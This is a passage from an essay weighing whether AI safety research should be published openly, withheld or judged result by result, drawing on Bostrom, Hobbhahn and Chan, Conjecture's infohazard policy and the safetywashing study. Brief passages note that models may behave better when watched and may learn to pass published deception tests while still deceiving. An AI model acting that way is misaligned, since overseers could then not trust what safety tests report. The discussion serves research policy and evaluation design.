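Averages can hide one result with a very large effect. If dangerous AI is ten years away, a single paper that brings it two years closer leaves only 80 per cent of that time, a greater loss than in any of the publishing rows above. In an older forum exchange, one safety researcher advised others not to worry because their effect on capabilities was tiny. Another replied that some people have a much larger effect than others, and that public advice should be written with them in mind because they account for most of the advice's impact. By that reasoning, Nanda's reassurance suits a student better than it suits the head of a leading team.

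Safety researchers have sometimes had effects far out of proportion to their numbers. People worried about AI risk helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and one critic of the headcount argument attributes a huge share of the last decade's capabilities progress to the two companies. But starting a company or training a very large model is a deliberate attempt to build more capable AI, so rules about publishing safety research would have done little to prevent either. RLHF is a more relevant example because it began as published safety research. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes Christiano's claim that such incidental gains are a small part of total progress.

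A single disastrous paper would not justify keeping all the others secret. If people can recognise it in advance, they can withhold it and publish the rest. If they can't, they have to weigh the small chance of such a paper against the certain loss from hiding everything, and they can't estimate that chance from the headcount argument.

The calculation also assumes that two researchers working for one year achieve as much as one researcher working for two. This is wrong for any safety research that has to be done in sequence, and Leake and Soares believe much of it does. Suppose again that dangerous AI is ten years away, and that the necessary steps take nine and a half years however many people help. Publishing leaves about 9.1 years with the largest spillover in the table, which is too few, and 9.9 years with a tenth of that spillover, which is enough. Publishing therefore causes the failure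 only if the last step would have been finished during the time that publishing removes. Secrecy succeeds only if it slows the steps by no more than six months in total.

Secrecy may also reduce a group's productivity by much less than half. If the spillover is large, as in the first row, secrecy is the better policy whenever it slows safety research by less than 9 per cent. With the smaller spillover, the limit is about 1 per cent. MIRI could argue that it came close to meeting such a limit, because few outsiders were using its results. Interpretability researchers who share software and build on one another's experiments would find the limit much harder to meet.

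Withholding results also hinders small groups more than large ones. A large company can keep a result secret and still have dozens of people working on it, while an independent researcher who does so has nobody else to check it. A critic of open publication in the interpretability discussion suggested keeping results inside a single research group, but had no good arrangement to offer independent researchers and small organisations.

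### More safety researchers, and machines that do research

The number of safety researchers has grown since people first made the headcount argument. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time, or the equivalent, on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If the technical workforce kept growing at 21 per cent a year, the rate the analysis fitted to its data, it would reach about 730 in 2026.

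A ratio of ten to one would then imply about 7,300 capabilities researchers. The ratio was Ryan's impression, not a count, so the true number could be very different. If there are 30,000, each safety researcher could advance capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher does, and about 98 per cent of the time would still remain.

But the estimate of safety researchers may be too low. One commenter, a safety researcher at a university, objected that it covers people at organisations known for safety but misses many academics who do the same work under another name. If there were three times as many safety researchers and still 7,300 capabilities researchers, 77 per cent of the time would remain with the largest spillover, and 97 per cent with a tenth of it. So the headcount argument weakens as the safety field grows, though it remains strong if each safety researcher adds little to capabilities.

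Other measures also show that safety is a small part of the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes it as a small share of AI research in both the United States and China. Shares within companies are harder to establish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* compares several companies, but its uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap.

Headcounts become less informative as AI systems do a growing share of the research at AI companies. Suppose a company has ten human capabilities researchers for each human safety researcher, and AI systems that do the work of ninety more capabilities researchers. The ratio is then effectively a hundred to one, and even the largest spillover from safety research would leave 99 per cent of the time, which strengthens the case for publishing.

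But AI systems could also make published work more useful to capabilities. One reason to expect little spillover was that busy people ignore most outside ideas, but an AI system could read every new paper and test each idea in a small experiment. If this made safety papers ten times as useful to capabilities, it would cancel the benefit of the larger ratio and bring the time available back to 91 per cent.

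AI systems can also do safety research, though perhaps not as soon as capabilities research. One forum author imagines that AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but greatly speeds up alignment research only in 2032, because alignment depends more on new concepts and has less clear feedback. In those two years, capabilities research would make twenty years of progress at the ordinary pace, and alignment research perhaps little more than two. The results most worth sharing would then be those that help AI systems do safety research or help people check what the systems produce. Methods for checking AI work that people can't easily judge themselves are called "scalable oversight". Another forum commenter believes that these methods make up a large part of the safety research inside AI companies, and that the companies probably don't want to publish them by default because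 they are also quite useful for capabilities.

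## The case for open publication as normal scientific practice

The researchers in the previous section publish because they expect openness to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Conventionally trained researchers seldom start by considering that danger. They publish so that other scientists can find mistakes in their work, and they expect anyone who wants to keep a result secret to give a reason.

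### What publication does for a science

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses four norms of science, described by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1942, to explain how a field comes to trust a claim. Under these norms, scientists share their findings, judge a claim by its method rather than by who made it, set aside their own interests, and try to prove one another wrong. The fourth norm depends on the first, because scientists can't try to disprove a result they haven't seen.

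Machine-learning researchers compare their models on shared public tests such as ImageNet. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, has a reproducibility programme that calls for the code, data and settings behind a result. A second team can use these to rerun an experiment and check whether a gain came from the new method, a programming error or chance. A student with little money can also start from someone else's working code instead of rebuilding it.

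A protest in 2018 showed how much the field dislikes barriers to reading and publishing. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called for a boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal due to launch in January 2019. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quotes a report in *Science* that by 15 May about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had signed a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. Dietterich wanted to make research easier for scientists with few resources, so the signatories also objected to journals that charge authors. According to Asian Scientist, the signatories included Yann LeCun, the director of AI research at Facebook, so support for the norm extended beyond universities.

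The boycott had a precedent in 2001, when the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* resigned together to found a free journal, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018). By 2018, nearly all the field's outlets were open, as Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported, so most researchers gave up little by signing. The signatories were also protesting against prices, and someone could sign and still think that a few results are too dangerous to publish at all.

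Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server where computer scientists often post their papers, admired the protest but thought the signatories might expect too much of free journals. Anyone can check an open paper, but he said that systematic quality control takes labour and costs money, even though servers are cheap.

Researchers also have personal reasons to publish. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, because this builds their reputation. He thought the motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who gain most from showing what they can do. This explains why the norm is hard to change, but it doesn't show that the norm is good for anyone else, since a young researcher gains as much from publishing a harmful result as a harmless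 one.

Some people also fear that secrecy will leave knowledge of AI in the hands of a few companies. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thought many people were right to fear such a concentration of power. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he points out that publishing algorithms does not equalise computing power. If everyone knows the same methods, whoever can afford the most computers has the advantage. Publication may therefore let a small university group understand and criticise a large company's model without giving the group any chance of building a rival.

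### Why faster progress can count as a benefit

Researchers who don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe consider it a benefit when safety research also improves a model's capabilities.

Bostrom fears superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than people, but he too expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. He gave the example of road accidents, which kill an estimated 1.2 million people a year and might eventually become rare with self-driving vehicles. If these vehicles could prevent half of the deaths, having them a month earlier would save about 50,000 lives. Bostrom accepted that AI might also help armies and oppressive governments, and that some people would lose their jobs. He thought economic growth would probably outweigh the job losses, as it had with earlier automation. He also noted that speeding up only the good uses is hard because basic research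 produces general methods.

A small increase in the risk of extinction would reverse this calculation. With about eight billion people alive, getting the vehicles a month earlier causes more deaths on average than it prevents if it raises the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000. People who think faster progress is plainly good must therefore believe that extinction is extremely unlikely, that a month doesn't change its likelihood, or that the other benefits of AI are much larger than the benefit of safer roads.

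Bostrom describes a much larger benefit. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. If it prevented all of them, getting it a month earlier would save about 0.08 per cent of everyone alive. Someone who cared only about people living now could then accept up to about 0.08 percentage points of extra extinction risk for each month gained. Bostrom notes that people who give future generations equal weight should probably focus on reducing the risk instead.

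### What researchers say about openness

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers about publishing. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

Each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and rated how openly researchers should share each one. A score of 0 meant that it didn't matter whether researchers shared the part, 3 that they should feel encouraged to share it, 4 that they would need a very strong reason not to, and 5 that they must share it every time.

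| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.8 |
| Results | 4.6 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.5 |
| Algorithms | 4.3 |
| Code | 3.7 |
| Training data | 3.5 |
| Trained model | 3.5 |

High-level descriptions of methods received the maximum score from 84 per cent of respondents, and trained models from 22 per cent. But a second team needs the code, the data and often the model to rerun an experiment, so respondents insisted least on the parts that make checking easiest. A large company can often rebuild a method from a good description. Researchers who follow the norm these answers describe may therefore do more to spread ideas than to help others check results.

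Zhang and colleagues also asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. They defined this as a discussion of the ethics of publishing that lasts at least an hour, includes the lead and senior authors, and could end in a decision to withhold parts of the research. When asked to consider how much of researchers' time this would take, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that institutions should do it and 33 per cent disagreed. Many conventionally trained researchers therefore accept that some work should stay private, at least in part. The survey took place a few months after the dispute over GPT-2, when misuse was often in the news.

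Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support such reviews, but they were not measurably less supportive of openness. This is weak evidence about people who fear extinction from AI, because the survey defined AI safety broadly enough to include making models robust and interpretable. Under that definition, 68 per cent of respondents wanted the field to give safety more priority.

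The survey's questions were about harm and ethics in general. None was about whether it would be bad for a paper to speed up AI, so the survey can't show how many researchers regard spillover as a benefit. Academics made up 80 per cent of respondents but 68 per cent of the people who didn't reply, although Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers on sharing. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a later survey with 2,385 responses, found support for opening parts of the reviewing process to the public. But it concerned how conferences judge papers, and researchers could support public reviews while holding almost any view about withholding dangerous results.

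### Why safety claims may need more openness than others

In July 2026 Navaie, of Lancaster University, argued that safety researchers should meet stricter standards of openness than the rest of the field. Researchers can show that a model translates Welsh by having it do so, but to show that a model will never deceive its users, they have to rule out deception even in situations nobody has tested, and the model may behave better when it is being watched.

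The harm an error can do differs too. People will probably still use a translation method that fails once in a thousand sentences, but the same failure rate could be disastrous in a system that controls something important. Navaie concludes that the more severe and harder to reverse a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. Researchers should therefore register their plans in advance, release their code and data, report failed experiments and, for major claims, have an independent team try to disprove the result.

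Safety researchers seem to be far from meeting this standard. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met the test for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attack on its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie scored the papers alone and counted only checks that the papers reported, so a replication published later wouldn't count.

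The pilot also weakens the simpler case for openness. Although all ten papers were available to check, none of their main claims had been independently checked by the time they appeared. Publication makes scrutiny possible, but somebody still has to pay for it and reward the people who do it, much as Ginsparg said of free journals.

Navaie would demand much less of early conceptual work. It would mainly have to label its guesses, track its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. MIRI's early theoretical work would probably qualify, since nobody was relying on it to show that a system was safe. The argument applies most strongly when a company uses research to justify releasing a model.

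### Openness in a later race

Bostrom's main objection to openness concerns the last stage before someone builds superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together, and none of them can slow down without losing the lead.

Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six months to design and test safety controls after the rest of its system is working. With an eight-month lead over its nearest rival, it can finish the controls and still be first. If published research has cut that lead to three months, a less careful developer can overtake it while it works on them. Bostrom raises the same problem for safety measures that make a system slower or less capable, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use them and stay ahead.

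The worry that publication narrows the gap between competitors is different from the fear that a paper will bring dangerous AI closer. If the leading company already knows a result privately, publishing it won't speed that company up but will help its rivals catch up. Bostrom thought a small increase in openness would only modestly affect the overall speed of AI development, and he worried more about the narrowing gap.

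Publishing safety methods can also give a developer with a small lead enough time to finish its safety work. A three-month lead is enough, for example, if a published method cuts the work on controls from six months to two. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided it didn't reveal too much about everything else. That condition is hard to meet for RLHF or interpretability, where people disagree about how much a safety paper reveals to someone trying to build a stronger model.

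He also thought openness might calm a race. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they come second have less reason to cut corners. But they need to believe the winner will keep sharing.

Bostrom suggested that openness does little harm while superintelligent AI is far away, because most results will have spread by the final stage of development anyway. This argument no longer applies once a developer thinks the final stage has begun. A developer could publish early and stop later, but rivals would have no reason to trust its promise to share if it could stop whenever it liked.

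### Checking safety claims from outside

Defenders of openness can reply that a developer's long lead is reassuring only if its safety controls work, which outsiders can't check in a closed project. Bostrom takes this concern seriously. Secrecy prevents outsiders from making a system either safer or more powerful, but like the commenter who replied to Leake, he thinks safety work gains more from outside criticism because it is harder to test. Outsiders may also care more about safety than people whose careers depend on a better product.

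Bostrom adds that the opposite could be true for an unusually altruistic group, because less conscientious outsiders might weaken its focus on safety. Many groups would probably claim to be that exception, and outsiders have little evidence to judge the claim if the group keeps its work secret.

Navaie thinks outsiders can check safety claims without seeing everything. Drug companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how to make the drug. An AI company could likewise publish its safety tests without the details that would help a competitor, show sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, or announce a result now and release the details later.

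Under Navaie's proposal, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would have to approve each restriction on publication. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do and when to reconsider the restriction. Its members would sign a public notice, and anyone could challenge their decision before a largely new committee. Results would become public unless a committee agreed to restrict them, which is the reverse of MIRI's default.

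The committee's questions suit a method for attacking computer networks better than a paper whose only danger is that it helps ordinary companies build stronger models, because such a paper has no obvious misuser to name. The comparison with drugs is also weaker when the safety result is itself a technique. A company can show that a pill is safe without revealing the recipe, but other researchers can't properly test a new training method unless they know what it is.

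## The case for deciding result by result

Supporters of selective publication expect most safety papers to do more good than harm and a few to do the reverse. They therefore need a way to identify the harmful ones before outsiders read them, and someone to decide what to withhold.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure

In April 2023, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a procedure in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, the LessWrong post where they also collected the opinions of Nanda and others. They wrote it for interpretability research, but most of it would work for any safety research.

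A researcher first estimates how much a result would help alignment and how much it could help someone build a more capable model. Hobbhahn and Chan gave rough guidance but put no numbers on either estimate. They thought foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can change how people design and train models. Probing, which looks for signs that a network represents a particular concept, seemed less risky to them, and a paper that finds one more circuit of a familiar kind seemed to carry very little risk.

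The researcher then chooses an audience:

| Form of publication | Likely readers |
|---|---|
| Private document | A small circle of trusted people, usually without newcomers |
| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but with an unusually high share of people who care about alignment |
| Paper on a public preprint server | Academics as well, who seldom count blog posts as research |
| Conference paper | A larger and more mixed academic audience |

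Promotion can widen the audience further. Nanda studied "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule. The work spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that most people in a large machine-learning audience care more about capabilities. They would therefore show a risky result only to a few trusted people and organisations at first, and publish a low-risk result widely.

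Sharing a result only with trusted colleagues can be the right choice even when full publication would do more good than harm. Suppose publishing a result would do ten units of good for safety and six units of harm by advancing capabilities, for a net gain of four. If sharing it privately would do seven units of good, and leaks would do one unit of harm, the net gain is six. This works only for a researcher who has such colleagues.

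Hobbhahn and Chan also claimed that "a small number of publishing decisions will carry most of the impact". Their example was the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has therefore learned little about whether it is safe to publish a major one. The benefits of publishing are just as uneven, so a major result shouldn't necessarily be withheld, but it deserves much more thought than a minor one.

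The major results may also be the hardest to judge. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capabilities papers that interpretability had inspired, but they expected better interpretability tools to help alignment and capabilities roughly in proportion. Their example was superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A breakthrough in understanding it might make language models much easier to interpret, but might also lead to designs that need a tenth of the computing power. One commenter thought researchers would often learn only years after publishing an insight whether it had helped alignment or capabilities more.

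Another commenter would withhold a result only if there were a specific reason to suspect it was dangerous. In this commenter's view, a physicist working on fission had good reason to think of bombs, but there was little point in hiding all physics just because it might lead to a bomb. That rule would spare most researchers a lot of worry, but like Nanda's question, it would miss the slow theoretical insights that Soares feared.

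Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some tests for deception in reserve, for a reason unrelated to spillover. If researchers publish a test, developers may train models to pass it, and the models could still be deceptive in ways the test doesn't cover.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior. Biologists can often refer such a decision to an institutional committee, but few AI safety researchers have one. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is an unusually detailed attempt to fill this gap. Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, expected some of its staff to discover ways of making AI more capable while looking for something else.

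The policy has three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Agreement from every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the company or another alignment organisation | Agreement from every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

When a project starts, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator", who was Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, choose its secrecy level. They discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, and who knows or needs to know about it. Any employee can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities start secret by default, so Conjecture was close to MIRI's position on this kind of work.

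A project can also become more secret. Whoever proposes the change has to convince the coordinator and usually the project's leader, and everyone who already knows the information goes on the list. The company warned staff to do this carefully, because a sudden effort to hide something can draw attention to it.

The rules cover published techniques as well as new discoveries. Staff mustn't reveal that the company is using, or is even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because this could draw attention to the technique. Leake later made a similar argument about ideas that are public but not yet widely known.

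Conjecture kept secrets within projects because it didn't trust a whole company to keep them. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all of them do is 21 per cent. Anyone who leaked information on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

Release is deliberately difficult because every project member has a veto. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, since one member's mistake is enough to block a good release. At the error rate in the earlier example, a project of five people would block a good release about 58 per cent of the time, though discussing the decision first should correct some of their mistakes.

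Secrecy also strained the staff. Many were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues, and colleagues talked largely about their projects. The company worried that lonely or stressed people would be more likely to leak, and considered letting a trusted friend into a secret project for emotional support.

The company wrote much more about who decides than about how to decide. It listed five examples of hazardous information, all about training networks faster, and put off writing better guidelines for choosing a level until it had tried the policy for some months. An employee with an unfamiliar kind of result would have to rely mostly on the judgement of the project's leader and the coordinator.

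### Work that is too risky to publish

Stephen Casper argued that work too risky to publish is often better not done, which is an objection to much of this secrecy. He said that other people may misuse or copy such work however careful its discoverers are, and he preferred research that is more clearly beneficial. Where risky work does go ahead, he wanted it done by people who wouldn't profit from it.

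He allowed for exceptions, such as helping a more cautious developer stay competitive. He also pointed out that many interpretability methods make a network easier to understand but worse at its task, and thought publishing those might be especially important.

The objection is strong against a project whose aim is dangerous from the start, but many researchers discover the danger halfway through. Stopping then doesn't remove what they know, and they still have to decide whom to tell. Avoiding a topic also leaves it to less careful people, although they may take years to get to it. Casper's advice is therefore most useful for choosing a project, and following it leaves a group with fewer publishing decisions later.

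### Measuring a method's effect on capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan estimated spillover by judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked safety researchers in 2022 to measure some of it, by reporting a method's effect on a general measure, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores, alongside its effect on safety. A method should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have anyway.

This demand concerns what a paper should include, not whether to publish it, but the same numbers could inform that decision. Their questionnaire also has authors describe a way the work could hasten general capabilities and say whether the method makes a model less useful or less intelligent.

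They filled it in for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered images. The method improves safety without advancing capabilities, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive. But they acknowledged that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. Testing the method only on image classifiers would not have revealed this.

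They also acknowledged that competitive pressure could discourage companies from using a method with these drawbacks. A company has no commercial reason beyond safety to adopt a method with no spillover, and it has a reason to avoid one that makes its product worse. Researchers who follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to avoid spillover may therefore produce methods that are safe to publish but that few companies use.

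### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and others tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's safety, measure anything different from capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.

They first put the twelve tests on the same scale, so that each had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is

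*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and his colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

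| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
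| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and call the result progress in safety. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse. They flattered users more and contained more information that could help someone make a weapon.

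Ren and his colleagues found it hard to guess these results in advance. For example, scores on older tests of resistance to attacks, which used altered sentences, correlated strongly with capabilities, despite persuasive arguments that such resistance has little to do with intelligence. Scores on newer jailbreak tests did not. They therefore recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. They didn't test interpretability, the field that Hobbhahn and Chan were worried about, because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the study has little bearing on that field.

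### What later studies found

Later studies support the finding that some safety benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, but they also suggest caution about individual correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently, so the correlation between "safety" and capabilities depends heavily on which benchmark is used to measure safety. The study also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked tests of reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

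The choice of score matters even within one benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether they were unsafe. Models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with how well they judged safe and unsafe records overall, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records they recognised as safe. This second correlation was 0.85 in the first nine models tested and fell as more were added. The safetywashing study used a larger sample of 26 models, but many of them come from the same few families, so its weaker correlations could easily change too.

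*PropensityBench* (2025) examines how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured general ability with LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The safetywashing study treated the same leaderboard, under an earlier name, as a benchmark for alignment, so researchers evidently don't agree on which tests measure capabilities.

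*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that people might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. A model may therefore become more dangerous overall while its scores for honesty and fairness improve.

### Why a correlation doesn't prove spillover

A correlation between honesty scores and capabilities is a poor reason to withhold a paper on honesty. The correlation is across different models, and the more capable ones usually had more computing power, which can raise both scores on its own. To find out what a method does, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without it.

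Suppose a new method adds eight points to the honesty of three models and doesn't change their capabilities:

| Model | Capabilities | Honesty before | Honesty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Large | 80 | 70 | 78 |

The method has no measured effect on capabilities, even though the correlation between capabilities and honesty is 1 both before and after the method is used. Conversely, resistance to jailbreaks correlates weakly with capabilities, but a paper on jailbreaks could still describe a trick that makes training cheaper.

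Ren and his colleagues knew that researchers can isolate a method's effect by using the same model throughout, but they didn't trust the field to keep doing so. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers are tempted to raise it by building a better model. The correlations are a good guide to choosing a benchmark, but a researcher can't use them to decide whether to publish a particular paper.

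### A method that improves both honesty and accuracy

A university team might invent a way of training language models that makes them both more honest and more accurate. A model is accurate if its answers are true, and honest if they match what it "believes". Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on honesty rather than accuracy, so the team needs a measure of honesty that doesn't rise just because the model becomes more accurate. The team asks the model factual questions, then asks them again after hinting that the user would like a different answer, and counts how often the model changes its answer.

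The team trains two copies of a model with the same data and computing power, using the new method on only one. It also tests a larger model that reaches the same accuracy through ordinary training.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70% | 20% |
| New method | 73% | 8% |
| Larger model, ordinary training | 73% | 19% |

Judging by the larger model, the extra accuracy explains only about one point of the twelve-point fall in switched answers. The method therefore makes models much more honest than ordinary progress would. But it also adds three points of accuracy. The ratio of twelve to three means little, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on the other. Cost is a better guide. If the larger model was 50 per cent more expensive to train and the method itself costs almost nothing, a lot of companies would be interested in using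 the method to get the same accuracy for two-thirds of the price.

Before deciding, the team should find out which part of the method causes the gain in accuracy. Perhaps the method combines a penalty for switching answers with a new way of filtering the training data. The team trains one model with only the penalty and another with only the filter, and finds that the penalty produces nearly all the gain in honesty and the filter produces nearly all the gain in accuracy. It can then publish a complete paper about the penalty, with a repeatable experiment, and leave out the filter. Casper would presumably also advise the team to stop working on the filter.

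Under Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure, if the team can't separate the two effects, it would send a private note to a few trusted researchers. Ideally, one of them could train a much larger model to see whether the accuracy gain persists. At Conjecture, the project would probably have become secret as soon as the team noticed the gain, and the team could release it only if every member and most of the outside advisers agreed.

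If the gain does persist, companies are more likely to use the method, so the spillover would also help spread the honesty. If they would have gained three points of accuracy in two months anyway, publishing might bring dangerous systems about two months closer. The team should publish if it expects the method to bring adequate safety closer by more than that. Two researchers who accept every number in the table could still disagree about whether it will. One who thinks dishonesty under pressure is central to the alignment problem may well expect it to, while one who thinks it is a minor fault that companies will soon fix anyway would keep the method private.

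## Information hazard or dual-use research: two descriptions of the danger

Two researchers can agree that a safety paper would help developers build stronger models and still disagree about whether that is harmful. In most older disputes about dangerous science, people feared that a terrorist, a criminal or a hostile state would misuse a result. People who worry about spillover into capabilities mostly fear that respectable companies will use the result as its discoverers intended.

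### Two definitions

"Information hazard", the broader of the two terms, comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term covers the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb, but also a relative's hints that spoil a match for someone planning to watch the repeat. Many effective altruists and rationalists know and use the term, according to Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*.

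Bostrom divided these hazards into many types. Both specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and general ideas can be dangerous. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. Drawing attention to a public fact can also be dangerous, because someone looking for a way to do harm has many options and doesn't know which to try.

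Spillover is what Bostrom called a "development hazard", in which progress in a field gives people new abilities that cause harm, even if they have no enemy. He also described how a country with a large military lead might make itself less safe by inventing better weapons. If it can't keep secrets for more than about one generation of weapons, its rivals will copy each new generation, and both sides will get very destructive weapons sooner while the lead stays the same. People who fear faster AI progress make much the same argument about a safety-minded company that pushes ahead of its competitors.

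Biosecurity policy has a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". According to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, a 2012 policy applied the term to life-sciences research that could reasonably be expected to produce something people could directly misapply. The misuse had to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences for public health, farming, the environment or national security. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered only 15 biological agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

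American policy no longer relies on this category. The government issued a broader version in May 2024 and gave institutions until 6 May 2025 to prepare. The day before that deadline, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace that version within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. It also bars them from funding life-sciences research in countries of concern.

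### Where the two descriptions differ

Bostrom's definition is wide enough to include deliberate misuse, so the useful comparison is between dual-use research and spillover.

| | Dual-use research of concern | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm | Someone who misuses the result | Ordinary developers who use it as intended |
| The feared use | Specific, such as making a virus spread more easily | A more capable model, which people could use for almost anything |
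| Who decides | The researcher, the institution and the funder | Usually the researcher or their employer |
| Evidence required | Experts expect a dangerous outcome with more than trivial likelihood | No agreed standard |

Under the 2026 policy, scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work might count as dangerous. If it might, a committee of at least five people at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits, and an independent body advises the funding agency. MIRI and Conjecture, by contrast, made their own rules and applied them internally.

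The standard of evidence probably causes more disagreement than anything else in the table. The 2026 policy excludes experiments if experts would consider the dangerous outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. Soares's fear about insights that resemble probability theory would fail that test, and it would also fail the 2012 test because nobody could directly misapply such an insight. Such an insight is still an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, but so is almost any basic discovery. A field that withheld only results with a specific, likely misuse would publish nearly every result that causes spillover.

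### Fission and influenza

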